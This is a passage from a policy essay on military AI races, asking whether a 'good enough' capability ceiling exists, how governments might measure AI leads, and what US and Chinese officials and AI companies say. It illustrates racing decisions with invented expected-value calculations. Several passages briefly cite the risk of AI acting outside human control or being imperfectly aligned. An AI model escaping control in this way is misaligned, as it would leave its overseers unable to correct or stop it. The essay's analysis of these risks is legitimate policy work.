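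But a bargain requires trust, which a larger lead may make harder to get. Suppose the occupier's offer is worth 60 to the rebels if the occupier keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't, while fighting on is worth 20. The rebels should accept only if they think the occupier is more than one-third likely to keep its word. Once they have disarmed, a vastly stronger occupier loses little by breaking its promise. Cleverer messages can't remove that problem, but outside guarantees or letting the rebels keep some weapons might.

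A population can comply after a total defeat even when the victor has no AI. Germany and Japan accepted occupation and new political systems after 1945, with very little armed resistance. Their governments had surrendered, their people were exhausted, and the western occupiers soon offered them recovery and protection from the Soviet Union. These cases show that what force can achieve politically depends on what people are asked to accept and what they expect if they refuse.

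### Limits that states choose

The stronger side sometimes failed because it refused to use brutal methods. Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrilla war relies on the enemy showing some restraint, because guerrillas leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. Russia defeated the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus in 1859 after felling much of Chechnya's forest, which exposed their mountain strongholds to heavy artillery. In South Africa, the British put Boer civilians into concentration camps to cut the guerrillas off from their support. As many as 28,000 women and children died there, more than the number of combatants killed on both sides, and the Boers surrendered. Brutality can also fail, as it did for France in Algeria, but a strong state's defeat does not always mean that it lacked the power to win.

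States hold back for several reasons, and AI would affect each one differently. Moral objections might survive any change in technology. Opposition at home might weaken if no soldiers were dying, and a ruler who wanted a massacre would no longer need thousands of people to carry it out. Fear of bringing in China or the Soviet Union limited the United States in Vietnam, but a state with a decisive advantage over every rival would have less to fear.

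However, political resistance is not a safe substitute for military strength. A population that no one can govern against its will can still lose its cities, its army and most of its people. North Vietnam achieved its aims, but only after losing more than a million fighters. Hamas kept control of part of Gaza, but much of the territory was left in ruins.

Refusing to cooperate protects a defeated population only if the enemy wants its cooperation. Past occupiers usually needed local people to grow food, run the railways and pay taxes, so even the defeated had something to withhold. A state whose robots did that work might want only the land or minerals, or to be rid of a rival, and it could achieve any of these aims without the population's consent.

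## Could a state know that it has enough, and stop?

A population that has lost its army may have nothing left to bargain with, so its government will want to be strong enough to avoid defeat. It can stop improving its AI at that point only if its leaders know roughly how much capability is enough and trust the estimate, so a limit that nobody recognises will not slow an arms race.

Even a state with a good estimate of how much is enough may not stop there. In the late 1960s the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy 77%. The United States then had around 30,000 warheads of all sizes. Many were for use on the battlefield or against Soviet missiles, and planners wanted a large reserve in case a surprise attack destroyed most of the force. The Soviet Union later built even more, while China kept only a few hundred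 for decades before it began expanding its arsenal around 2020. All three governments could do Brodie's arithmetic, but they wanted different things from their weapons.

### What a government would have to measure

Suppose a nuclear state has 500 warheads and wants 50 to survive an attack. It can count its warheads and test its missiles, so the main unknown is whether an enemy could destroy more than 90% of the warheads. That depends largely on the enemy's missiles, submarines and sensors, and satellites can see many of these. For years, American and Russian inspectors also counted the warheads on some of each other's missiles. AI that found hidden weapons would make the estimate less reliable, but the government would still know what it needed to estimate.

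Nobody can count AI capability in this way. The usual measure is how many months one country's models trail another's on tests. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's average of seven months, calculated from public release dates. It adds two more because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. These estimates agree fairly well, but they don't show what such a lead would do in a battle. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be and how long it must last.

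Computing power should be easier to count, because chips are physical objects. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a 9 to 1 advantage over China, but only about 3.5 to 1 for a leading American company over a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk cites 16 to 1 for the top American companies over the Chinese ones. All three ratios may be right, since they measure different things, but a general would draw very different conclusions from each.

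Measurements also go out of date quickly. On 19 November 2026, a single issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An army that took six months to organise an exercise might test a system that the manufacturer had already replaced.

A further difficulty is that AI, unlike a warhead, has civilian uses. The same model can answer customers' questions or help direct drones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the Chinese army is already buying commercial models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and argues that a government could field a new capability within weeks. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in this argument. But a rival clearly can't tell from the size of a data centre how much of it would be available for a war.

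The best model may be the wrong thing to measure. *From Data to Victory* points out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same security flaws as Mythos, the model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. It argues that a "good enough" model in use beats a better one still in the laboratory. But such a model is enough only for one task. A country that finds only some of the flaws in its networks is still exposed to a rival that finds the others.

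### If being first gains little

Weisiger expects only modest gains from being first with a military AGI, so he thinks governments would have weak reasons for secrecy, haste and preventive war. Secrecy protects a head start and skipping safety tests saves time, but neither helps much if arriving a few months earlier brings little advantage. A government also has little reason to bomb a rival's laboratories if it would be about as secure after the rival succeeded as it was before. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of faster AI would be available well before AGI, so the country that came second would already have much of what the winner had.

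A country that had enough to deny could even stop on its own, without a treaty. Diminishing returns alone would not make that safe.

Weisiger acknowledges that his inference depends on what leaders believe. He expects the pursuit of military AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. One government that accepts such claims may be enough to start a race, because its rivals will see it hurrying and may wonder whether it knows something they don't. Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry, whether or not their models would win wars.

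### When a small chance justifies a race

Someone could accept that Weisiger is probably right and still want to race, because losing to a rival with a decisive advantage would be so bad that it is worth doing a lot to avoid even a small chance of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 5% chance that no ceiling exists. If there is no ceiling and its rival wins the race, the government loses 1,000. Racing prevents that loss but brings a smaller one of 30.

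expected loss from stopping = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

cost of racing = 30

The government races even though it is 95% sure that no decisive lead is possible. Suppose hurrying also adds a 3% chance of an equally bad disaster, such as losing control of the AI.

cost of racing = 30 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 60

Stopping is now better. Any added risk above 2% would be enough to change the decision.

The calculation assumes that, if there is no ceiling, the rival is certain to win if the government stops and certain not to win if it races. It also treats the race as a single decision, measures money and lives on one scale, and compares averages, although a cautious government might care more about the worst case. The table shows how the result changes if some of the numbers are different.

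| What racing adds | Cost of racing | Loss averted if racing always works | Loss averted if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster | 30 | 50 (race) | 25 (stop) |
| 3% risk of disaster | 60 | 50 (stop) | 25 (stop) |
| 1% risk of disaster | 40 | 50 (race) | 25 (stop) |
| 3% risk, with both losses ten times as large | 330 | 500 (race) | 250 (stop) |

The added risk might be as low as 1% if the rival would race anyway and its haste could cause the same disaster. In the last row, the losses are so large that the original cost of 30 hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether racing removes more risk than it adds.

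The comparison depends most on the assumption that racing averts the loss. If it does so only half the time, stopping is better in every row. Two equally matched rivals can't both expect better odds than that, since at most one of them can win. Halving the 5% would have the same effect, but nobody has a good way to choose between 5% and 2.5%.

A country that is already ahead can also slow down without stopping. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow them too. Parrack argues that the United States could increase its lead by using twice as much computing power for research as China does, and use the rest of its computing power for safety, security and other work. If slowing down left the rival a one-in-four chance of overtaking,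 the expected loss in the example would be 12.5, less than the expected loss from racing in any row. But Parrack warns that the lead means little if China can steal the models. Both arguments support keeping a lead at lower risk, not doing without one.

### What governments and companies say they need

The American government wants a lead in AI and has set no upper limit on it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". In January the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, told its commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. In the calculation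 above, this in effect treats the added risk of disaster as too small to change the decision, though the department's memo estimates neither risk.

According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

China's army aims to match or surpass the American one by the middle of the century. Wang and colleagues quote a professor at a Chinese military university who hopes AI will create "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. They found little discussion in Chinese military journals of escalation or of AI acting outside human control, so published Chinese military thinking also largely leaves out the added risk of disaster. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's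 *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

AI companies talk more about the dangers of racing, but they want leads too. Anthropic hopes the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It dislikes the word "race", which it says wrongly suggests a finish line, and argues that a close contest would discourage safety work. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a coordinated slowdown that would keep the United States ahead. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally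 Discovered the Hardest Test*).

OpenAI has gone further and proposed a ceiling. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as confidence in safety grew. The company would rather give up superhuman AI than risk losing control of it, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. But in October Altman told staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for others to coordinate, according to a report by The Information relayed in Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). OpenAI's ceiling would also depend on what level of AI capability people can control, and that level may be higher or lower than a country needs to defend itself.

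### Tests that could locate the level

Military exercises could supply some of the missing evidence. Two otherwise equal forces could fight repeatedly, one with the newest AI and the other with a system that was 6, 12 and then 24 months older. If the force with the older system avoided decisive defeat almost every time, whatever the gap, its system might be enough to deny an enemy victory. If it did worse as the gap grew, the level that is enough would be higher or would not exist. Such tests would need many repetitions, because a force that avoided defeat in all of 30 exercises could still have a 10% chance of losing the next one.

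A handicap trial would measure how many troops better planning can replace. A human staff would command a full brigade, and the AI-led side would give up troops until the two were evenly matched, as a stronger chess player may start with fewer pieces. Suppose the AI-led side could give up 10%, 20%, 25% and 26% of its troops with four successive models. This would suggest that better planning could replace about a quarter of a brigade and that further models would add little. But the results might also level off because the umpires allowed only familiar tactics.

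Games offer some published results of this kind. Odds chess roughly measures how large a handicap greater skill can overcome, and each doubling of Obscuro's thinking time in Fog of War chess helped less than the one before. But both games have fixed rules, whereas in cybersecurity an AI can find new methods, and gains there were still large in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos than in all of 2025. The number of fixes does not show who would win if both sides had such a model.

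The American armed forces are setting up places where they could run better tests. Under the January memo, elite units and technology companies will try out ways of fighting with and against AI in a project called Swarm Forge, and a second project, Ender's Foundry, will develop simulations. The first demonstrations were due within six months. The memo also calls for the newest models to be available within 30 days of their public release and for their effect on missions to be measured. Those measurements could show whether each new model still improved results. But the projects are meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and an officer who reported that last year's model was good enough might meet with disapproval.

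In the first version of the calculation, with no added risk of disaster, a government should stop once it thinks the chance that there is no ceiling is below 3%. If it starts at 5%, it needs a result that is about 1.7 times as likely if a ceiling exists as if none does. If the loss is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.3% and the result has to be about 17 times as likely.

Exercises may not provide even the weaker evidence, because they use existing weapons. Much of the remaining 5% comes from the fear that superhuman AI will invent something new, and repeated successful defences with today's drones and tanks would be about equally likely whether or not that fear was justified. Tests of how fast AI designs, builds and fields new weapons would be more informative, but they would take longer and the results would be more secret.

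A government that found good evidence of a ceiling would want its rival to believe it too. The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that a new dialogue should include exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing the results of military exercises would be much harder, because convincing evidence of how well a country could defend itself would also help an enemy look for weaknesses.
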